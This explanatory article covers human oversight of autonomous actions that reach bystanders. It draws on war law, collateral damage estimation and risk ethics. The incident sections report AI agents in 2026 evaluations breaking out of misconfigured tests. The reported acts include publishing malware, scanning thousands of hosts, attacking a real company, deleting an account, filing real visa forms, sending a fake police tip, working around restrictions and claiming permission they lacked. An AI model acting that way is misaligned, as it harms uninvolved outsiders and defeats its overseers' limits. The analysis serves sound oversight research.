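# Human oversight of autonomous actions that affect people outside the intended target

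## What an action without a specific target is

Human oversight of autonomous systems means judging, limiting and stopping what machines do on their own, and answering for the results. Much of it concerns decisions about a particular person, such as a loan applicant or a patient. Other actions have no specific target. A program may publish a file, scan a range of network addresses, write to strangers or release something that copies itself, and these actions affect whoever they reach. Those people did not ask for the action, usually cannot see it coming, and may have no way to find the person who started it. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, and its most exact vocabulary comes from the law of war.

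### Systems, operators and bystanders

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It can be simple. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts mines as a crude example in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). An *AI agent* is an autonomous system that is built on an AI model and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defines AI agents more loosely, as AI systems that pursue goals "with limited human supervision", and doesn't specify how limited.

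Most agents consist of ordinary software wrapped around a language model, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the two interact. The software passes a user's request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model returns text and instructions for using those tools. The software accepts or rejects them, runs the tools, takes in what has changed and usually repeats the process. Nothing happens in the outside world until the software runs a tool, so a person could check the model's instructions before the software carries them out.

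The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets an autonomous system to work and can change or stop it. The *target* is the person, object or other system that an action is meant to affect. A *bystander* is anyone the action affects who is neither its operator nor its target and has not agreed to it. An action's *reach* is every person and system it could affect, by any path, for as long as its effects last.

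Even a routine purchase can affect many people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a company. The order can reduce a rival's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, change the risk to workers, though neither the rival nor the workers helped authorise the agent. Economists call a harm of this kind an externality. These bystanders were not consulted, but they were not necessarily wronged, since a rival who loses a sale to fair competition has no complaint.

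### Wrong target, side effect, no target

Suppose an agent has to send an invoice to one customer but sends it to another with the same surname. This is a targeted action that hits the wrong target. A reviewer who compared the address on the draft with the address on the order would catch the mistake.

A targeted action can also reach its intended target and still burden other people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that queries the right data service, run by another company, but sends millions of queries an hour and slows the service down for everyone else. Nobody listed these bystanders beforehand, but a reviewer could have found them by starting from the target and asking who else depends on it.

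An *untargeted action* is one whose recipients the operator does not choose individually, so it affects whoever comes within its reach. For example, an agent might upload a software package to a public library, and the package then runs on the systems of strangers who install it. Comparing addresses or working outwards from the target does not help here, because the action has no address or target. The people affected select themselves, many of them long after the review is over.

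Untargeted actions are the hardest to oversee because there is no named person whose interests a reviewer can check. Someone reviewing a loan refusal can open the applicant's file, see whether the income figure is right, and phone the applicant to ask. When the action is a software upload, the reviewer has to think, unaided, of the kinds of people and organizations it could affect, such as a hospital that installs updates automatically or a hobbyist who never reads the documentation, and reason about their interests.

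A little arithmetic makes the difficulty plainer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats expected harm as a product of four factors: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and the propagation, which is how far an error repeats or spreads before somebody corrects it. Harm to outsiders is then a sum:

harm to others = the sum, over every party reached, of (probability of failure × exposure × authority × propagation)

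The sum for the misdirected invoice covers at most two people. The sum for the overloaded data service has a term for each user, and the company that runs the service could probably count them. Nobody can list the terms for the uploaded package in advance, because the number of affected parties keeps growing after the upload. The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation anyway, but for an untargeted action it fails at the early step of listing the parties, before anyone estimates the factors.

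Whether an action is targeted is a matter of degree. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, has drafted guidelines on web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft for public consultation, classify scraping by how specific and restrictive the collection is, regardless of the software used. Scraping is targeted if it follows criteria, such as collecting only pages in one language or on one topic, and untargeted if the program follows every link it discovers. Untargeted scraping can start from a short list of addresses and expand to cover a large part of the internet, and the organisation responsible may have little idea whose data it holds. The EDPB acknowledges that identifying and informing the people concerned is often difficult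 and sometimes "objectively impossible".

Under this scheme, changing one line of a crawler's instructions can move it from one class to the other. Even a targeted scrape may collect data on thousands of people nobody individually chose, if its criterion is as broad as a language. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the operator has narrowed down who the action will affect.

Untargeted actions are harder to review than targeted ones, but they are not necessarily worse. A flood warning sent to everyone is beneficial, while a fraudulent message sent to one person can ruin them.

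### The law of indiscriminate attacks

The Geneva Conventions are the main treaties protecting people in war, and their first Additional Protocol, of 1977, adds rules on how armies may fight. It rests on a principle of distinction: parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines them in three limbs:

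- (a) attacks "which are not directed at a specific military objective";
- (b) attacks with a weapon or tactic that nobody can aim "at a specific military objective";
- (c) attacks with a weapon or tactic whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

In each case the attack must, as a consequence, be of a kind that strikes military and civilian alike.

States adopted the article by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that the fourth paragraph was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invader, but entered no reservation to the provision when it later ratified the Protocol. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, from its study of customary law, the three parts of the definition now bind states that never joined the treaty and also apply in civil wars.

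Limb (a) covers attacks in which nobody aimed the weapon at a specific target, however accurate the weapon is. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC legal adviser giving his own views in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Conduct of Hostilities* (2015), notes that this limb depends on how the attacker uses a weapon, not on which weapon it is.

Limb (b) describes a fault in the tool. Gisel's standard example is the German V-1 and V-2 rockets of the Second World War. He also reads the limb as covering weapons that are too inaccurate for the circumstances, so the fault can depend on how and where the tool is used. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the M-87 Orkan rocket could not hit specific targets at the range it was fired from. Similarly, according to a British military manual, a wide-area weapon may be permissible against tanks scattered across an empty desert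 and impermissible against a single communications site in a crowded city. A separate customary rule covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful everywhere.

Limb (c) covers attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An army might aim a biological weapon precisely at a barracks, but the disease would still spread. Fire and water can also fall under this limb, depending on how an army uses them. This is the least settled part of the definition. The ICRC admits that the limb "begs the question" of what the limits are, and answers, based on state practice, that it concerns effects nobody can control in time and space.

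Autonomous weapons raise problems under all three limbs. The ICRC defines these as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and strike targets without further human intervention, in response to sensor readings that match a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. Their users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that, before activation, the user must assess every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes during that time. In its view, activating one without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles might trigger it would already be an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC presents this as existing law while campaigning for a new treaty, and states disagree about some of the steps,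 including when an "attack" by such a weapon begins. By the ICRC's reasoning, an operator who cannot say what a system might hit has not aimed it, so that ignorance is part of the fault.

### What carries over to civilian systems

The same three places to look for a fault apply here: the use, the tool, and the effects. An agent that could choose its recipients but messages everyone in an address book has a fault in use. A crawler that cannot distinguish a company's page from a private diary has a fault in the tool, at least if the sites it can reach include diaries. A program that copies itself from machine to machine has a fault in its effects, however carefully somebody chose the first machine. The remedies differ, since better instructions will correct the address-book error but not the self-copying program. Gisel's point about setting also applies, because a test script that is harmless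 on a closed network may be indiscriminate on an open one.

Civilian law has begun to use the idea directly. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The absence of a target is part of what makes the practice unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the ban alongside those on social scoring and harmful manipulation.

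The prohibition as a whole does not carry over to civilian actions. Article 51 governs acts of violence in armed conflict and separates what a party may attack from what it may not. A company running an agent has no class of people it may lawfully harm, so hitting the intended target does much less to justify an action than it does in war. An indiscriminate attack is also always unlawful, while most untargeted publishing is ordinary and welcome. Calling a civilian action indiscriminate is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but whether it is acceptable depends on other tests, including proportionality, which requires that expected harm to bystanders not be excessive in relation to the expected good. Limb (c) also carries over only in part, because it relies on limits set by the rest of the Protocol, and no single text sets such limits for a civilian operator.

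### Four forms of human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives a working definition of oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight takes four basic forms, which differ mainly in when the person acts.

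With *approval of each action*, a person reviews every step and can refuse it. A system that needed approval for everything would not be autonomous, so operators tend to require it only for selected actions. Approval suits the misdirected invoice because the approver can see the error on the screen. When an action has no specific target, a single approval covers everyone within reach, and the approver can see the file but not the people it will affect.

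*Live monitoring with power to stop* lets the system run while somebody watches. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This is true of a benefits decision that can wait in a queue, but a published file takes effect when it goes up, so the person watching can prevent only the next one. An agent can also act too quickly for anyone to step in. In the purchasing example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the agent misreads a page and places forty orders before anyone looks, while a clerk who made the same mistake would have placed one.

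Even for weapons, sources disagree about how much a human can achieve by stopping the system. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that control in the usual engineering and military sense means being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and that nobody can do this once an autonomous weapon is launched. The ICRC's 2026 paper reports that almost all such weapons in current use, with the major exception of mines, have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. Verdiesen's claim therefore looks too general for weapons. It fits untargeted actions better, because a stop command reaches the system but not the copies, messages or beliefs it has already spread. An earlier ICRC working paper (2019) described supervision and the ability to deactivate a system as a minimum requirement but "no panacea".

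*Limits set in advance* restrict what a system may do once it starts. For weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting the type of target and the duration, scale and area of use, and allowing use only in situations where no civilians are present. A civilian equivalent can be as simple as restricting a web crawler to one domain. Such limits are particularly useful when an action has no specific target, because the operator can set them without knowing who falls within them. They also make other forms of oversight easier, because they leave a reviewer with a set of possible outcomes small enough to think through. Their weakness is that somebody has to foresee how an action could get past them.

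*Later audit* examines the record once the action is over. Verdiesen places it under accountability, the backward-looking part of responsibility, in which people explain what they did so that others can learn from it. Audit comes too late for the first people harmed, but when an action has no specific target, it may be the first chance to identify them. The findings then have to reach beyond the party who gave permission, because according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the party who needs a remedy is often someone else.

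## Finding out who could be affected, and how many

To judge or limit an untargeted action, people first need some idea of whom it could affect, which they have to work out from how its effects can spread. Several well-documented examples from 2026 involved AI agents, and most were accidental.

Four of the incidents came from security tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three of the incidents. A longer assessment on 9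 September added the fourth, which Anthropic's first search had missed, and withdrew part of the original explanation.

### Open publication

During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The intended victim was a fictional company, but 15 real systems installed and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. The model then reached a live database at one of these firms.

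A reviewer who guessed beforehand who would be affected would probably have got it wrong. Security scanners, archives and mirror sites collect new packages regardless of who made them, so a package from an unknown publisher with no users may still be downloaded during an hour online. Archives and mirror sites may also keep their copies after the original has gone.

Fifteen systems ran the package in one hour, but far more could have been affected, including those of every programmer who might have installed it if PyPI had been slower to act. The security firms that received it were also about the best-prepared recipients possible, and one of them still lost control of a database.

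People who receive a message directly are easier to identify than people who download something published. After AI agents sent mass thank-you emails in 2025, somebody could at least read the list of addresses, whereas a publisher often has only a download count.

### A search that widens

The number of people a system could affect can also grow while it is running, typically because it cannot find its target. An internal research model at Anthropic was attacking a practice machine that shut down midway through the exercise, when its 24-hour time limit expired. While looking for the machine, the model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into the systems of a real company, which it had mistaken for another contestant's practice machine.

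A similar incident, the last one Anthropic found, happened in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it got into an outside party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.

A written plan for either exercise would have named one machine, so a reviewer working from the plan would have counted one. That count holds only while the machine is there. The reviewer also has to work out what the system will do if it can't find its target or fails against it, which deserves particular attention for AI agents. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and "works around a restriction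 instead of stopping". The company said most of the behaviours it disclosed that October were of this type.

When a model searches for a target, it helps to count both the systems it scans and the systems it breaks into. The research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into those of one company. For most owners, a scan means a few lines in a log and perhaps an alert to investigate. The larger count still matters because the model could have attacked any of the 9,000.

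### Mistaken identity

For another exercise, the outside firm had given its fictional company the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of the session attacking the practice machine without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company's website. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded the email addresses of the site's 433 users, read chat histories and deleted a user account. It stopped only when the service stopped responding. Anthropic judged this incident's impact the most serious of the three it had found by July.

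Comparing names could not catch this mistake, because the names matched. A web search for others with the same name before the exercise began would very likely have caught it. The search would also have identified the bystander exactly, which is rarely possible with the other paths.

### Real recipients taken for practice ones

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, listed four kinds of behaviour, including Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company did not name the organisations involved, but said some of the websites in the report belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Press reports soon identified two of the cases.

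Claude filed 20 US visa applications during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that the State Department had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity. The agents turned to the live government site after their practice environments failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). Fortune reports, in what appears to be the same case, that the model should have stopped before submitting the forms.

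In the other case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages, with no particular recipient in view. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, posing as someone who might know about a killing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the site flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic did not find the submission for more than two months.

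Anthropic says the cases in its October report "had minimal real-world impact", and the press accounts give no reason to doubt it. In Philadelphia, though, the impact was minimal because a spam filter that Anthropic did not run caught the tip. If the tip had got through, it could have affected detectives, the victim's family and anyone it seemed to implicate.

The two cases differ in what a reviewer could have foreseen. Whoever set up the visa exercise presumably knew which real website the practice version imitated, and could have asked what would happen if an application went there. When a program picks pages at random, any website with a working form could receive a submission. A reviewer couldn't list all those sites, but could list kinds of form, such as benefit claims, emergency reports and complaints about named people, and would quickly see that some should never receive invented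 answers.

### Load on shared services

Some actions, such as downloads by web crawlers, do little harm individually but a lot together. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, reported in spring 2025 that the bandwidth used to download multimedia files from its sites had grown by 50% since January 2024. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), it attributed the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

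The foundation also found that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views, so a bot's visit was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers and can serve them cheaply, while crawlers request obscure pages that the central servers have to supply each time. The programmer Simon Willison, who highlighted the 65% figure in a short post, argues that there is "no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia because it offers its content as bulk downloads (Willison, 2025).

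Smaller sites have fewer resources to absorb the load. The digital rights group EFF reports that website operators everywhere have seen a drastic increase in automated traffic and mostly blame AI companies. The Engelberg Center at New York University surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums about bots up to May 2025. It warns that institutions with problems were more likely to reply, so its survey describes the problems without establishing how common they are. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, March 2026) describes a handful of rich companies extracting volunteers' work "at industrial scale".

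Reviewing crawlers individually misses their combined load. Suppose a small archive's server can handle 50 requests a second, and 100 operators each send it one request a second. Each operator can truthfully report using 2% of the server's capacity, and each reviewer might approve that, but together the crawlers demand twice what the server can handle. A better estimate starts from the recipient's spare capacity and assumes that other operators are doing the same.

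The people affected also include other users restricted by a site's defences. Wikimedia notes in slides on bot traffic that measures against badly behaved crawlers "can impact all reusers not just those causing issues". A researcher who has always downloaded pages slowly and politely may be blocked because of someone else's crawler.

### Whether the system notices bystanders

In each of the incidents in Anthropic's security tests, the model came across evidence that its surroundings were real. The incidents therefore help show whether an operator can rely on a capable model to realise that it has reached real people, and stop. Anthropic later replayed three of the transcripts from chosen points, altering the evidence to see what would have changed the model's behaviour.

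| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What it did | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs | More proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero |
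| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was an elaborate simulation | Carried on until the session timed out | Strong hints that the systems were real did not deter it. A flat statement that they were real always stopped the original plan |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised a real company | Stopped attacking that company | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |
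| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Carried on until its budget ran out, after failed attempts to quit | Anthropic did not replay this transcript |

In July, Anthropic took a fairly hopeful view of the first three incidents. It considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, and it noted that the newest model had stopped on its own. It also cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents prove little. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the models' beliefs and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The 5.5% result suggested that the newest model's decision to stop had been partly luck.

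Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise real systems, but this ability helped little once it had committed to a plan. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the top of a task that runs for hundreds of actions may therefore protect outsiders less than its author expects.

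Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly wrote that the company and its users were real, but treated them as willing participants. When asked whether it had permission to be there, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had none. To recognise bystanders, a system therefore has to establish both that the people are real and that they have not consented.

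Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. All of these results come from the company that built the models, and other language models did much of the grading. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. For now, it seems safest to count the people who could be affected on the assumption that the system will not recognise bystanders.

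### Estimating how often

Finding the paths establishes who could be affected. An operator also wants to know how often it will happen, and the July report allows a first estimate. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected outside organisations:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426, or about 4.3 per 100,000 runs

A rate estimated from only six cases is imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000.

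Would a pilot have revealed the problem? If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a pilot of 1,000 runs at the observed rate, this is

(1 − 0.0000426)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The pilot would show no failures about 96% of the time. An operator who was reassured by this and went on to a million runs should expect about 43 failures.

The same formula shows which failure rates a clean pilot can rule out. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n*. After *n* clean runs, one can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean pilot of 1,000 runs rules out only rates above 300 per 100,000, about 70 times the rate that Anthropic observed. Ruling out the observed rate would take about 70,000 clean runs.

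These calculations assume that every run carries the same risk, which is almost certainly false. If risk differs between environments, where a pilot takes place can matter much more than its size. Suppose that only 1,000 (an invented figure) of the 141,006 runs took place in an environment with the relevant flaw, and that these produced all six failures. The failure rate would then be 600 per 100,000 in the flawed environment and zero elsewhere, so the average of 4.3 per 100,000 would be wrong for both. A pilot of 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce at least one failure in the flawed environment, while a pilot of any size would produce none in a sound one.

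The choice of denominator has a similar effect. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security, and found no further cases of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1.5 per 100 million transcripts, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. Both rates are correct, but someone about to start a security test should use the rate in security tests, because including millions of transcripts of other work lowers the rate without making the test safer.

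The failures were also correlated. Four of the six runs found in July were attempts at the same exercise, and all four hit the same company. One outside firm had built the environments for all the incidents, and in every case a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Depending on the purpose, one could count six failures, three incidents or something close to a single mistake.

A clean pilot is much less informative when its runs are correlated. Suppose 1,000 runs are spread over ten environments, and each environment leaks either in every run or in none. The operator then has only ten independent observations. If all ten environments are clean, the operator can rule out only leak rates above about 26% of such environments. Testing ten new environments would help a good deal, but more runs in the same ten would add nothing.

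Failures that share a cause can hit the same company repeatedly, whereas independent failures would spread small harms among many people. Repeated attacks seem to have happened to the company that was attacked because of its name. While attacking it, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

A failure rate doesn't show how many people each failure affects. One of the six runs scanned about 9,000 targets, one reached 15 systems through a published package, and the other four all attacked the same company. The average is about 1,500 systems per run, but no run was close to that number. Most of the total comes from scans that probably did little damage, while the worst harm that Anthropic found fell on a single company. When the numbers are this uneven, a reviewer will learn more by describing the worst plausible case on each path and roughly how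 many people it would affect than by using the average.

### How armed forces estimate harm to bystanders

Armies have tried to make this sort of estimate routine through collateral damage estimation, in which military staff predict how a planned strike will affect nearby civilians and civilian property. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a 2009 instruction from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out the American version. The procedure has five levels, and staff go on to the next only if the current one leaves a concern unresolved.

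1. Staff confirm what the target is and look for civilian or protected places inside the widest hazard area that the available weapons could produce. If there are none, they rate the risk as low and stop.
2. They repeat the check using the size of the target and the hazard area of a broad class of weapon, such as guided bombs.
3. They match a specific weapon to the target, looking for one whose effects will not reach the neighbours.
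4. They refine the plan, for example by changing the fuze or the direction of attack, and allow for how the surrounding buildings are constructed.
5. If civilian buildings are still within the hazard area, they estimate casualties from what each building is for, how large it is and how many people are likely to be inside at that time of day.

A commander then decides whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, or passes the decision to someone more senior.

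The order of these steps makes sense outside war too. The first test is crude but takes little effort, and it errs on the side of caution, so staff can clear the easy cases without a detailed study. At the middle levels, staff look for a less harmful way of doing the same thing, so the estimate improves the plan as well as describing it. They count people last because that is the hardest part and often unnecessary.

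The method leaves out a good deal, some of which the instruction acknowledges. It does not account for people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also excludes secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off a hidden store of ammunition, and assumes that the weapon works and the crew makes no errors. A rating of "low" means that the predicted harm falls below a threshold chosen in advance, so people could still be hurt.

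The calculation also depends on identifying the target correctly. *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014), law professor Gregory McNeal's study of the American procedure, reported that misidentification was behind about 70% of the cases in which planned US operations harmed civilians. In those cases, even a flawless calculation could have been for the wrong building. *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch's study of the invasion of Iraq, described a related problem. American forces made 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, locating many of them by satellite phone signals that were accurate only to within about 100 metres, which is too imprecise for a calculated hazard area to be much help. The strikes killed dozens of civilians and none of the intended targets.

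Other critics have compared the predictions with what happened on the ground. For *The Uncounted*, published in the New York Times Magazine in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. The sites were in areas of heavy fighting, so the ratio may not hold for the whole campaign, but sampling alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap suggests that the coalition often failed to learn of the deaths it had caused, which would have prevented staff from correcting the errors in their method.

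The ICRC has long argued that attackers must also take into account foreseeable effects that take time to appear. For example, a strike on a power station may injure nobody at the site but cut off the pumps that supply a hospital with water. A procedure that considers only the area around an explosion will tend to miss such effects, because the people affected live outside that area.

Most of these gaps have close equivalents among AI agents. The security firms that installed the PyPI package resemble the unpredictable passers-by, and Opus 4.7 thoroughly attacked the wrong company. The hazard area is harder to apply to software. It works for bombs because blast and fragments weaken with distance, so people beyond some radius are safe. Software has no such radius, because a package published in one place can run anywhere a minute later. An operator who wants to start with the easy first test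 therefore has to create a boundary, for example by running the agent on a closed network, and check that the network is really closed.

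## When it is acceptable to put bystanders at risk

Even when an operator knows roughly whom an action could affect and how often it might go wrong, they still have to decide whether to go ahead. A failure rate of four in 100,000 might be tolerable if each failure sends a stranger a duplicate email, but intolerable if each one cuts the power to a hospital ward. Besides severity, the operator has to consider that the people at risk never agreed to it and that many of them will gain nothing from the action. Philosophers call putting others at risk in this way *risk imposition*, and they disagree about when it is permissible, even in simple invented cases.

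### Forbidding all risk, or adding it up

The most protective rule would forbid anyone to put a bystander at risk. Killing a stranger violates the stranger's rights, and in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) asked "how slight a probability" of such a harm also violates someone's rights. If any probability does, nobody may drive through a town, and most other activities would have to stop as well.

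This problem is usually called *paralysis*. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right. The other is to allow the right to be overridden, as long as whoever overrides it pays compensation.

Nozick identified a problem with setting a probability below which a risk does not violate anyone's rights. People who believe in rights generally hold that stealing even a penny violates them, so they recognise no minimum size for a certain harm, and it would be odd for them to recognise a minimum probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) concedes that a slight chance of a large harm is not the same as a slight harm, but he argues that any particular number would have to come from outside the theory of rights. He reports that the most common proposals for a negligible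 risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and adds that these levels are not acceptable merely because people have accepted them.

Such thresholds work especially badly for untargeted actions because they apply to each person separately. An action that gave everyone on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of death would stay within the stricter limit and kill about 8,000 people. Setting a threshold for each action also fails to limit the combined risk from many actions, as does reviewing crawlers one at a time. A thousand operators could all comply and together expose one person to a risk of about one in a thousand.

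It can also be unclear whether people who are stopped from putting others at risk should be compensated. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick held that a protective agency may stop people from enforcing their rights privately when this exposes their neighbours to open conflict or the fear of it, but must compensate the people it stops. That seems fair when a precautionary ban takes away somebody's livelihood. The case for compensation seems weaker when a company merely wanted to avoid paying for a closed test network.

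Judith Thomson tried to preserve the victim's right while leaving people free to act. In her essay on imposing risks, a woman turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held both that the woman ought not to have caused the death and that she was permitted to turn on the stove. A critic replied that these claims cannot both be true and that the first should be rejected. The dispute matters for oversight because a reviewer can judge only the act itself, in this case turning on the stove. The reviewer's approval need not settle whether anyone has a claim afterwards.

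The opposite approach permits any risk that raises total welfare. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for everybody, and selects the action with the highest total. Hansson tests it with a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas leads to 10, so under this approach the manager should send the repairman. Hansson agrees that this would probably save lives, but thinks a rational manager could refuse out of fairness to the repairman.

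The sum also does not account for who benefits. If a product saves ten million users ten minutes each, it saves them about 190 years in total. By that sum, the gain more than offsets the deaths of four bystanders who each had 40 years left to live. Few people would accept the trade, and the bystanders' families would be right to question adding the users' ten minutes together at all.

Judging an action by its outcome gives an operator no guidance before acting, which is when the operator needs it. Hansson's counterexample to this approach is an engineer who sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, so on this view she did the right thing. By the same reasoning, the false murder tip that Claude submitted in Philadelphia was harmless because a spam filter happened to catch it.

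### Consent and fair exchange

Putting bystanders at risk would be acceptable if they all consented. A patient who agrees to an operation has accepted its risks, so those risks don't have to be justified by benefits to other people. But if every risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed, each resident could veto every other resident's car and coal fire. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". The operator of an untargeted action usually cannot ask for consent, because it has no list of people to ask. A community can sometimes decide collectively, as some have about gene drives, but the people who might install a software package don't form a community.

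Many philosophers therefore turn to *hypothetical consent*, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would hold in it, or how likely they were to hold any given one. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi imagined the same choice but gave each person an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the rules with the highest average welfare. A small risk of death spread over a large population could easily fail Rawls's test and pass Harsanyi's. Hansson concludes that the result depends on the attitude to risk built into the thought experiment, and that the consent adds little.

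People's attitudes to risk also vary. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that whatever single threshold is set, some people could reasonably reject it, and defends a version of contractualism that takes individual preferences into account. This is a sensible correction when someone can learn those preferences, but the operator of an untargeted action cannot, and would have to assume that some of the people the action could affect are cautious.

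Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what can override it. He reaches his rule by revising simpler ones. Requiring only that the benefits outweigh the risk would allow anyone to be sacrificed for other people's gain. Requiring that each risk bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would ban traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for her. But she benefits from a system in which everyone may drive, so the rule should count the benefits of the whole system. It should also cover exchanges of different risks, since one person may live beside a factory whose products she never buys and buy the products of another factory that endangers somebody else.

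A further change is needed because one class of workers could bear nearly all the danger and still be slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson ends by proposing that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this proposal preliminary.

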